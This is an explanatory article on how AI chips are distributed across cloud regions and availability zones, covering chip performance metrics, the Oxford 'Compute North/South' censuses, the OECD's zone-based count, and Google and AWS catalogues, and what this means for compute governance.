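# Concentration of AI compute in a few cloud regions, and its use in compute governance

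## How clouds rent out AI chips, and what compute governance is

AI compute is the computing capacity used to build and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialized chips in data centers, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead of buying their own. The cloud companies group their data centers into regions. Only some regions offer AI chips, and the newest chips are in the fewest regions. Compute governance is the idea that governments can oversee AI by controlling these chips or using information about them. Whether that can work depends partly on where the chips are and which companies run them.

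### The chips and how to measure them

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, consists mostly of large tables of numbers called parameters. Using the network means repeatedly multiplying those tables by the input. An ordinary processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this because it fetches values from memory and writes the result back for each calculation, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic.

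The graphics processing unit (GPU) partly solves this problem with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. On a typical training job, a GPU can do about ten times as much work as a CPU, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. But it is still a general-purpose chip and has to read and store intermediate results at every step. Google's own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), arranges its multipliers in a grid, 256 by 256 in the latest versions. Each multiplier passes its result straight to the next, so the chip does not access memory during a matrix multiplication. This specialization narrows its range of uses. A TPU cannot run a word processor, and Google Cloud advises against it for programs that branch often or need high-precision arithmetic.

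AI computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Researchers state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which manufacturers confusingly abbreviate to FLOPS. Chips handle 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but with less precision, so a speed figure is hard to interpret without the bit length.

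US export controls deal with this by combining the two. The Commerce Department agency that writes them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defined a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets already count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

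Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a GPU it sells for data centers, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard version. According to a footnote, this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Using the listed speed would double the result. The 16-bit speed, listed as 1,979 with sparsity, must also be halved, and 989.5 × 16 gives the same TPP. Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to put a data-center chip in the most tightly controlled class, and an H100 has more than three times that.

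Because data centers hold many different chips, researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Ten thousand chips that are each half as powerful as an H100 make 5,000 H100-equivalents. But neither TPP nor a conversion based on arithmetic speed accounts for how fast a chip can exchange data with its neighbors, which matters a great deal for training. An H100 can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own links and at 128 gigabytes per second over a standard connection.

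### Why training needs linked chips

Training is the process of setting a model's parameters by showing it data. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the output was, calculates a small correction to every parameter, applies the corrections and repeats the process with the next batch. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). One H100, at its peak 16-bit speed, would need about 320 years to do that many operations. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days if coordinating them took no time.

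Coordination takes time because the chips are all working on one model. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The groups then have to combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Large models also do not fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes before training begins. Engineers therefore split the model, giving different layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism) or dividing single multiplications among several chips (tensor parallelism). In tensor parallelism the chips often have to wait for each other's results, so engineers keep that traffic on the fastest and shortest links.

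Communication between GPUs takes longer the farther apart they are. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network on which Meta trains models across more than 100,000 GPUs. It reports delays 7 times as long between racks in the same section of a data center as within a single rack, 15 times as long between sections, and 30 times as long between buildings. A cluster of that size often needs several buildings, so Meta puts them close together and joins them in one network. Much smaller jobs also have communication problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus language model on a Swiss public supercomputer, attributes the main limit at large scale more to the links and software that join thousands of accelerators into one job than to the speed of the chips.

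Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Each request is independent of the others, so a company can put copies of the model in many data centers and send each request to whichever is free or nearby. Each copy of a very large model runs on several linked chips, and Si and colleagues cut response times for one of Meta's models by 15% to 80% just by improving communication among the chips that served it. But these groups of chips are small and do not need to be near each other. A country with a modest number of accelerators can therefore host a good deal of inference without having a site large enough to train a leading model.

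AI developers used to train each large model at a single site, but this has been changing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centers, although neither company has published the distances between them. Developers are spreading training out largely because it is hard to get hundreds of megawatts of electricity at one location. Newer methods also let copies of a model train separately for longer before they synchronize. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what already exists between data centers. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. A 12-billion-parameter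 model is small compared with leading models, so this does not prove that the largest training runs can do without a big site. It does support the statement in *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) that the single-site requirement held "until recently".

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates tend to confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across its own distant sites. In decentralized training, many volunteers or small firms pool their chips over the internet, with nobody in charge. Distributed training makes a run harder to locate but still leaves a single company to deal with. Decentralized training could leave neither a clear location nor a single responsible company, and startups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way by 2025. In *How far can decentralized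 training over the internet scale?*, the research group Epoch AI puts growth at around 20-fold a year but still considers it unlikely that such projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

### How a customer rents a chip

To rent accelerators, a customer picks a provider and opens an account. The customer then chooses a cloud region, which is a cluster of linked data centers in one geographic area, and an availability zone within that region. A zone has its own power supply and one or more data centers, and it is the smallest location a customer can pick. Finally, the customer chooses a machine type, which has a fixed amount of processing power and memory and, in some cases, comes with accelerators attached.

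The zone matters because two zones in the same city can have different chips. Google Cloud's GPU table from July 2026 lists three zones in Frankfurt, but only one has H100s, under the machine type "A3 High". The other two have only weaker GPUs. TPU versions also vary by region and zone, according to Google Cloud. A listing does not guarantee that a machine is available. For H100s in one of its Belgian zones, Google warns that capacity is limited and tells customers to contact their account team.

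Cloud providers use "region" and "zone" differently. Amazon's cloud business, in AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, promises at least three zones in every region, many kilometers apart but all within 100 km of each other. Google Cloud calls its regions and zones "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources", and has set up "AI zones" with large numbers of accelerators away from the ordinary zones of the same region. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* places one of them in Austin, though it belongs to the Dallas region, about 300 km away. Another is in Lincoln, Nebraska, and belongs to a region based in Council Bluffs, Iowa. The distance adds a little network delay for customers, and it means that anyone who maps accelerators by region name may put them in the wrong city or even the wrong state.

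### Who runs the chips

Everything above describes the public cloud, which is computing capacity that any paying customer can rent on demand. In *The geography of AI compute*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes the public cloud from two other kinds of AI compute, private clusters and government-funded facilities. Meta's 100,000-GPU network is a private cluster, built for Meta's own models. Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, is a government-funded supercomputer for researchers.

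A company can both rent out AI chips and use them itself. Google, for example, rents TPUs to customers and also trains its Gemini models on them. Other developers have close partnerships with a cloud company, which may set aside whole sites for them. A cloud provider can therefore own a site whose chips are never available to the public.

The operator is the company that runs a data center or provides cloud services from it. It may lease the building, and it may not own the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar term "compute provider" for the legal entity that owns and operates data centers, including firms that mainly supply themselves. Otherwise an AI company could escape any rule for providers by building its own data center.

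The public cloud is by far the easiest of the three to study, since providers have to tell customers what they offer and where. But it is only part of the total, and a list of machine types by zone would not show how much compute is concentrated at the largest sites. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

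### Compute governance

Compute governance is the use of control over compute, or of information about it, to govern how people develop and use AI. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to restrict than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are released. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that large amounts of compute are easy to detect, because they require thousands of chips and a great deal of power. They also argue that people can be denied access to chips, that the chips' capacity is easy to measure, and that a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Relatively few companies also run the largest clusters. A government may therefore be able to monitor AI development, or steer or stop some of it, through the firms that make, sell and operate the chips.

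Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which compute governance measures, if any, would be desirable. They also warn that some dangerous specialized models need little compute, that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and that monitoring can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

To act, a government needs to know where the chips are and who operates them. Location matters because a state can send inspectors to a building on its own territory, cut off its power or require a permit for it. The operator matters because it has to answer the government's questions and carry out its orders, and it may have its headquarters in another country. For example, a US company may run a data center in Malaysia for a customer in Singapore, which gives each of the three governments a different kind of leverage over the data center. A cloud provider's catalogue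 shows the operator's name and an approximate location for the accelerators it lists, but it omits the number of chips and all private clusters.

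## Censuses of cloud regions that offer AI chips

Even without chip numbers, providers' catalogues show which countries have accelerators for rent. Researchers at the University of Oxford used these catalogues to count the cloud regions offering such chips, first in October 2023 and again at the end of 2024. In both counts, most countries had no accelerators for rent. The OECD then adopted the method and now counts availability zones instead of regions.

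### The October 2023 census

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) covered six cloud providers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They used each company's website and customer interface to list its regions, matched each region's name to a city, and noted whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia GPUs there. Three of the GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100, were successive flagships. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions that Nvidia made to keep selling to China under US export controls, but the US later extended the controls to them as well. The researchers found neither of these two on any public cloud, in China or elsewhere.

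The census covered 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five GPUs. Hong Kong counts as a country here because its legal system is partly separate and cloud companies list it apart from mainland China. The following figures come from the census's country table.

| GPU and launch year | Regions worldwide | In the US | In China | Countries with at least one |
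|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 101 | 22 (22%) | 27 (27%) | 30 |
| V100 (2017) | 81 | 17 (21%) | 19 (23%) | 27 |
| A100 (2020) | 48 | 18 (38%) | 9 (19%) | 17 |
| H100 (2023) | 9 | 8 (89%) | 0 | 2 |

China had the most GPU regions, and China and the US together had almost half of the total. The US led only in regions with newer chips. It had about a fifth of the regions with V100s and all but one of the regions with H100s. The number of countries with the chip fell from 27 for the V100 to two for the H100, the US and the Netherlands.

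The H100 figure is the weakest of these numbers. It covers nine regions, and the chip was in its first year on the market, so the figure may reflect little more than which orders Nvidia filled first. The A100 figures are better evidence of a lasting difference because that chip had been out for three years. It was available in 18 of the 22 US regions with GPUs, but in only 30 of the 79 elsewhere.

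The country table also disagrees with the paper's text in a few places. The text says that only the US had more A100 regions than V100 regions, but the table shows Israel, Italy and Sweden each with one A100 region and no V100 region. Latin America has five GPU regions in the text, but its rows in the table add up to six. The subtotal for the European Union is 11 GPU regions, but the rows for its member states add up to nine. These discrepancies do not affect the overall pattern, although the EU figure matters for comparisons with later counts.

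### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best AI chip their cloud regions offered. They considered A100s and H100s the most relevant to training, and called the 17 countries with either chip in at least one region the "Compute North". These included the US, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Israel and India. In the 13 "Compute South" countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland, the best chip was the V100, which may be too slow for training but is adequate for inference. The remaining countries formed the "Compute Desert".

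The categories are meant to show how a government could use its authority over local data centers. A Compute North government could require developers to submit their algorithms and data for audit before training a model on chips in its territory. A Compute South government could at most decide which finished systems may run on local chips. People in the Compute Desert depend on AI services developed and run abroad, though a rich country there could use diplomacy or build its own machines.

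This scheme probably overstates the influence of the smaller members of Compute North. A country needs only one region with A100s to qualify, so India, which had one, is in the same category as the US, which had 18. Several experts the researchers interviewed thought that developers could usually train in a distant region with little loss of performance, so if a country with a single suitable region demanded audits, that region's customers could train elsewhere. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, add that the census considers only location, although the operator's home government may also have legal authority over a data center. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider this issue.

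The categories fit some countries badly. Taiwan, whose company TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing, is in Compute South because its one cloud region offered only V100s. Finland is in the Compute Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. LUMI did not count because it is not a public cloud and because its GPUs come from AMD rather than Nvidia.

The census placed nine of the 39 countries with cloud regions in the Compute Desert, including Belgium, Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. This label may understate what these countries have, because the researchers looked for only five GPU models. A region with only weaker GPUs counted as empty, even if those GPUs were good enough for inference. The researchers also left out Google's TPUs "for logistical reasons", which affects Google's regions most, though they noted that TPUs probably make up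 a significant fraction of all AI compute. A country's classification can also change quickly. By July 2026 Google was listing H100s in Belgium.

### Why the chips cluster

Lehdonvirta and colleagues looked for explanations by interviewing ten people between October 2023 and April 2024. Five were researchers, three worked for large cloud providers and two worked in policy. The team recruited them through its own professional networks, and several of the quoted answers are openly guesses. The interviews provide hypotheses, only some of which the census can test.

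Export controls explain China's position fairly well. The US forbids sales of A100s and H100s to China, but Chinese providers had bought some A100s before the ban, which accounts for the nine regions that offered them. The V100, which is exempt from the controls, was the most common Nvidia GPU on China's clouds. One interviewee thought any smuggled chips were probably in private clusters, because a cloud company that advertised them would risk losing its legal supplies from Nvidia. The lack of H100s in Chinese cloud catalogues is therefore weak evidence about how many H100s China has. TIME made the same point and cited reports of a black market worth many millions of dollars.

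Export bans do not explain why Switzerland or Brazil had only V100s, but slow diffusion might. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution network at home, so new chips may reach American data centers first. One interviewee assumed that nearly all new GPUs went to North America at first and that Europe "by now" had significant clusters as well. If slow diffusion is the main reason, the gap between countries should narrow as each generation of chips spreads.

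The other possibility is path dependence, in which an early lead sustains itself. Few cloud customers train advanced models, and those that do find one big cluster more useful than the same chips spread over many sites. Providers therefore want "a few super units", as one interviewee put it. The first large group of companies and researchers training big models was in the US, so providers built their most powerful training capacity there. Developers in other countries could then rent it remotely, so their growing demand did not lead providers to build similar clusters in those countries. If this is the main reason, the concentration will last.

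Inference is different because users notice latency, the delay before a response arrives. A voice assistant is unpleasant to use if the server is too far away, and moving large amounts of data far costs money. Providers therefore have good reason to put inference chips near their users, which would explain why the old V100 was available in 27 countries.

Rules about data may also draw training chips abroad. Japan had three A100 regions, the UK two and France one, and each country had the same number of V100 regions. All three have considerable AI development of their own, and legal or political obstacles may keep some developers there from sending data to the US. One interviewee said that public bodies and companies in Europe already needed to train models of GPT-4's class on data that could not leave the continent, and expected the big providers to respond. This explanation is plausible,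 but six A100 regions are little evidence for it. Ireland and the Netherlands also had equal numbers of A100 and V100 regions, but possibly because some of the big providers use both countries as infrastructure hubs.

### The 2025 census

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the census with nine providers, which together have about 70% of the global market. It added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. The data come from the end of 2024, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished.

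According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* (2025), researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had only chips suited to inference. US companies operated 87 of the 132. In other accounts of the research, the New York Times gives 32 host countries, and Deloitte quotes the Oxford Internet Institute as saying 34.

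Accelerators seem to have spread since October 2023. The number of countries with training-grade chips rose from 17 to 24. The US went from 22 regions with accelerators to 26, but its share of the world total fell from 22% to 20%. The EU went from nine regions (by the sum of the country rows) to 27, one more than the US.

Part of this change may come from the 2025 census's new design. The three European providers cannot account for much of it, since they operated only six regions worldwide. US or Chinese companies therefore operated at least 21 EU regions, more than twice the number in 2023. The choice of chips may matter more, because the 2025 census includes accelerators from makers other than Nvidia, and some regions may have been added to the count without installing new chips.

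Counts fell in some countries. In 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s, but in the 2025 census Brazil is the only South American country with any public cloud AI compute. China's count fell from 27 to 22. Providers may have retired old chips, or the researchers may have raised the standard for inclusion. The published totals fit either explanation, so it is safer to treat the two censuses as separate snapshots than as a trend.

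Even if training chips really were spreading to more countries, that would not settle the dispute between diffusion and path dependence, because most of the chips could still be going to a few enormous sites. A census of regions would record only the rise in the number of countries. The census found that the US, China and the EU host 75 of the 132 regions with accelerators, whatever the size of those regions, but the New York Times reported this as more than half of "the world's most powerful data centres".

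The data are also almost two years old, and providers have kept building. S&P Global (2026) counted 16 cloud regions in service in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in February 2026, up from seven in 2021. Oracle plans one region in Kenya and two in Morocco, which would be the first in Africa outside South Africa. These figures cover all cloud regions, whether or not they offer AI chips. In the 2023 census, those five Middle Eastern countries had nine regions, only two of which offered any of the five GPUs.

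### The OECD's count by availability zone

In October 2025 the OECD published its version of the method, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Like the 2025 census, it counts the regions of nine providers. The OECD's summary of the paper gives results only from a "pilot study", which is the October 2023 census. At that time, 13 OECD members had chips suited to training, and four more had chips for inference only (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey, according to the census's country table). The other 21 members had neither. The summary's figure of 101 regions in OECD countries covers all cloud regions, with or without GPUs. The worldwide total of GPU regions is also 101, by coincidence.

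The OECD has since automated the count, which now covers availability zones instead of regions. A program queries each provider's API, the interface through which customers' software looks up and rents machines. It retrieves the provider's regions and zones, then the machine types offered in each zone, and then the chips in each machine type. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
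|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A40, A100, H100, B200 and B300; AMD MI300X; AWS Trainium2; Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10, A30 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P40 and P100 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, which takes far less compute than building it. The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones without GPUs in a fifth group. For each country, the OECD then divides the number of zones in a tier by the total number of zones.

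This fixes one gap in the 2023 census, because TPUs and several other non-Nvidia accelerators now count. But the list of providers is shorter: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Exoscale. Huawei, which was in both Oxford censuses, is missing, so the data is less complete, especially for China. The OECD intends to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs.

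The OECD publishes the country results on its website, where the figures change as providers alter their offerings. It advises caution when comparing versions, because its snapshots may reflect changes late. It designed the compute data partly for the OECD.AI Index, a wider comparison of national AI capabilities released in February 2026 (OECD, 2026).

The top tier is very broad. A zone gets the same rating whether it has a few A40s, which are cards from the A100's generation that Nvidia built largely for graphics, or thousands of B300s, which are data-center chips two generations newer. The sorting is also inconsistent in at least one case, since Google's TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2.

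A tier describes only what a single chip can do. The APIs do not show how many chips a zone has, so a Tier 1 zone may be unable to train anything large. A zone can also still qualify for Tier 1 with the A100, which was Nvidia's best chip six years ago, in 2020. If the boundary stays where it is, more countries will reach Tier 1 as old chips spread, even if they get no closer to the leaders.

The country shares are percentages of each country's own zones, so they don't measure how much of the world's AI compute a country has. Suppose one country has a single zone with a few A40s, and another has 40 zones, 20 of which offer B300s. The first would score 100% in Tier 1 and the second 50%.

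Finally, the number of zones depends on how providers divide up their data centers. Amazon has at least three zones per region, so a new Amazon region with A100s in every zone adds at least three Tier 1 zones to a country's total. Another company could sell the same number of chips from one zone and add only one. If a provider split an existing zone in two, the country's count would rise without any new chips. Region counts have the same weakness. In October 2023 China had 36 cloud regions and the US had 27, but the census does not show whether the average Chinese region was as large as the average American one.

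### Presence without quantity

Each of these counts gives a region or zone with a handful of chips the same weight as one with tens of thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed people who considered the real differences large. They said that some regions have so few GPUs that only a few customers can use them at once, or that only small models can be trained there in a reasonable time. Providers treat chip numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees, including the three from cloud companies, was willing or able to give any.

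But they generally agreed that US regions probably have more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere. If so, the region counts understate American dominance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the US hosted about 75% of the combined performance of AI supercomputers, meaning large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15%. In the 2025 census, from about the same time, the US had 20% of the regions with accelerators and China 17%. The supercomputer figures include private clusters and government machines, so the two sets of shares are not directly comparable. But the gap between 20% and 75% is far too wide for region counts to serve as a proxy for computing power.

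## What providers' own catalogues list by region and zone

In 2026 Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS both listed their newest GPUs only in the United States, while each rented out a cheap inference GPU from 2018 in 17 countries. Their documentation lists the machine types available in each region, and Google's also lists them by zone. It covers chips that did not exist at the time of the Oxford censuses.

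### Google Cloud's GPUs

Google Cloud's GPU table from July 2026 covers 87 zones in 32 regions. Google lists machine types instead of chips, so the counts below are based on the GPU in each machine type. The GB300 and GB200 are systems that link up to 72 Blackwell GPUs over Nvidia's fastest connections. The B200 is a Blackwell GPU that comes in ordinary eight-GPU machines. Hong Kong and Taiwan count as countries, as in the 2023 census.

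| GPU | Zones | Regions | Regions in the US | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GB200 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B200 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| H100 | 23 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| A100 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| V100 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 39 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| T4 | 52 | 23 | 7 | 17 |

Two of the GB300 zones are in Columbus, Ohio. The others are in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Ashburn, Virginia. The GB200 is also available in the Netherlands, and the B200 in the Netherlands, Finland, Japan and Singapore.

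Newer chips are sometimes available in more regions than older ones. Google lists the H100 in more regions than the A100. It lists the V100 in only five regions, although the V100 was the most common of the five GPUs in the October 2023 census. The most likely reason is that Google has been retiring V100s. That makes it more plausible that some of the South American regions missing from the 2025 census had lost their old chips.

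The RTX PRO 6000 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, yet Google offers it in 12 countries, including Indonesia, Italy and Saudi Arabia. It is a card for graphics and inference that lacks fast direct links between GPUs, and customers in Iowa can rent a fraction of one. So Google does send new chips abroad quickly, but it concentrates the linked machines that suit large training runs. This fits what cloud experts told the Oxford researchers about training and inference.

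### Amazon's GPUs

AWS's most convenient public table covers Capacity Blocks, which are reservations of AI machines for a fixed period. The B300, B200 and H100 figures below come mainly from the September 2026 version of AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. The T4 figures come from cloudonaut's *Worldwide availability of EC2 instance types*, an independent count over 34 AWS regions. Cloudonaut probably collected its data between November 2025 and June 2026, judging by the chips included.

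| GPU | Date | Regions in the US | Regions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | December 2026 | Northern Virginia, Oregon | None |
| B300 | September 2026 | Northern Virginia, Oregon, GovCloud East | Seoul, Hyderabad, São Paulo |
| B200 | September 2026 | Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, GovCloud East and West | Mumbai |
| H100 | September 2026 | Northern Virginia, Ohio, Northern California, Oregon | Stockholm, London, Tokyo, Mumbai, Sydney, Jakarta, São Paulo |
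| T4 | By June 2026 | Northern Virginia, Ohio, Northern California, Oregon | 17 regions in 16 countries |

Rubin is the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. AWS opened its Rubin machines to customers on December 1, 2026 (Buck, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, 2026). *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), AiSeek's summary of AWS's notice, lists the version with 72 linked GPUs in Northern Virginia and the eight-GPU version in Oregon.

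GovCloud is a separate set of regions for US government agencies and their contractors. That leaves ordinary customers with four regions that have B200s and five that have B300s. None of these regions is in Europe, where Google has B200s in two countries.

The reservation table is an incomplete list of where AWS keeps its chips. AWS (2026) announced B300s in Hyderabad and São Paulo on August 28, but the table lists only the Hyderabad ones. The gap is much larger for A100s. Customers can reserve them in three regions, all in the US, but cloudonaut found them in 15 regions across 13 countries. It also found H100s in Canada, which the table omits.

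AWS's region names can mislead in the same way as Google's. The company attaches smaller sites in other cities, called "Local Zones", to its main regions. It offers reservations of GB200 systems only in the Dallas Local Zone, which formally belongs to the Northern Virginia region nearly 1,900 km away.

Amazon also designs its own accelerator, Trainium. Customers can reserve the full-size machine, which holds 16 second-generation Trainium chips, only in Ohio. Melbourne and São Paulo have a small version with one chip. Under the OECD's rules, these one-chip machines would be enough to put a Melbourne zone in the top tier.

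There is good evidence that Microsoft Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave have the newest chips, but less evidence of where those chips are. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that Rubin systems were already running at all three companies and at Google. But Google's GPU table from the same month lists no Rubin machines. A provider can evidently run a chip before listing it in its public catalogue, perhaps for testing or for selected customers.

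### How quickly new chips leave the US

In October 2023 the Oxford researchers found H100s in only two countries across the six clouds they studied. By 2026 Google and AWS alone offered them in 15 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Taiwan, which were in "Compute South" in 2023. Much of the American lead in H100s in 2023 therefore existed because the chips were new, as the slow-diffusion explanation predicts.

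AWS and Google have not brought training chips to Switzerland or South Africa, which were also in Compute South. In Zurich, both companies' only GPU is Nvidia's L4, which the OECD considers too weak to train large models from scratch. AWS's best GPU in Cape Town is the T4, and Google lists no GPUs in South Africa.

Each new generation of chips also starts in the US. AWS released the B200 in Oregon in May 2025 (*Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available*, 2025) and took 13 months to bring it to a region outside the US (*Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)*, 2026). By then the B300 had been on sale in Oregon for seven months. The B300 spread faster, reaching three other countries within about ten months of its release. Rubin followed in December, again only in the US.

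Almost any chip thus becomes available to rent in other countries after about a year, but the best one available at any moment is usually still in the US. A rule that covered only regions with the newest hardware would therefore apply mainly to American sites, while a rule with a fixed threshold, such as the H100's performance, would cover sites in more countries every year. These conclusions rest on only two companies' listings.

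### Google's TPUs

Only Google makes TPUs, so their publicly listed locations are all in Google's own regions. A Google Cloud table from February 2026 lists TPUs in 17 zones across 11 regions. Seven of the regions are in the US, and the other four are in Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and Chile.

Ironwood, the newest TPU version in the table, appears in two zones, both listed under Council Bluffs, Iowa, but one is an AI zone that is probably the site in Lincoln, Nebraska. The previous version, Trillium, is in eight zones, including one each in Tokyo, Santiago and Eemshaven in the Netherlands. Old TPUs have not spread to as many regions as the T4. The v2, from 2017, is in three regions, and the v4 is only in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

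Google's region in Santiago, Chile, has Trillium TPUs but does not appear in the GPU table, so a census limited to Nvidia GPUs, like the one in 2023, would find nothing there. The 2025 census found AI compute in no South American country except Brazil, but that result is already out of date because Chile now has TPUs.

The TPU table also gives a rare indication of quantity, because for the oldest versions Google lists the sizes of the groups that customers can rent. The largest v3 group in Eemshaven has 2,048 cores, or 1,024 chips, while the only v3 group size available in Iowa has four chips. If Google can deliver what it lists, Eemshaven has at least 1,024 v3 chips. For newer TPUs, the table gives only the version.

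The table omits the TPUs that Google keeps for its own models and any that it installs at other companies' sites. The map could therefore be badly incomplete for TPUs overall, even if it is accurate for those Google rents out by zone.

### Why a listed chip may be unobtainable

Customers cannot always get a machine that the catalogue lists. Cloud companies set quotas on how many machines of each type an account may run, and a new customer may have to ask for a higher quota before renting a large GPU machine. Even customers within their quota cannot rent a machine if other customers are using them all.

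With a Capacity Block, an AWS customer reserves and pays for a set number of machines on set dates, up to eight weeks ahead, and cannot cancel. A block can last up to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Each block can include at most 64 machines, and one organization can reserve at most 256 for any date.

This is enough for a very large training run. At eight GPUs per machine, 256 machines contain 2,048 GPUs, which, if they were H100s running for 182 days at slightly under a third of their peak speed, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The customer would first have to find that much free capacity. The machines would fill four blocks, and AWS promises to place machines close together only within a block.

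Customers often have to negotiate for the most powerful machines. When AWS released the B300, customers could reserve it through Capacity Blocks but had to contact an account manager for on-demand reservations, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). A month later, AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) described the GB300 systems as "generally available" but named no region and directed buyers to a sales representative. GB200 systems need special launch permission, according to AWS's *Launch Options*, a comparison tool on an AWS staff site. The tool carries a warning that the availability it displays "reflects technical capacity, not launch permissions". Some machines are in preview, meaning the provider has announced them but not yet opened them to everyone.

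Google warns that H100 capacity is limited in Belgium, one Iowa zone and Sydney, which has its only Australian zone with the chip. Australia therefore counts as having H100s on Google's cloud even if Google turns down a customer who asks for them there.

Evidence of how often customers are refused capacity is mostly anecdotal. In a question on AWS re:Post's *All Content tagged with Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer reported repeated "insufficient capacity" errors in Frankfurt when trying to start a machine with an L40S, a mid-range GPU, for inference. This suggests that shortages affect more than the newest training chips, but one complaint cannot show how common they are. A proper study would request the same machine in every zone at regular intervals and record the refusals, ideally from several accounts because quotas and permissions differ.

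Providers commit some capacity to a single customer and never offer it on the open market. AWS, for instance, sells Rubin machines through what it calls AI Factories to customers that require control over where and how their systems run. These machines may be in a country whose public regions have no Rubin machines.

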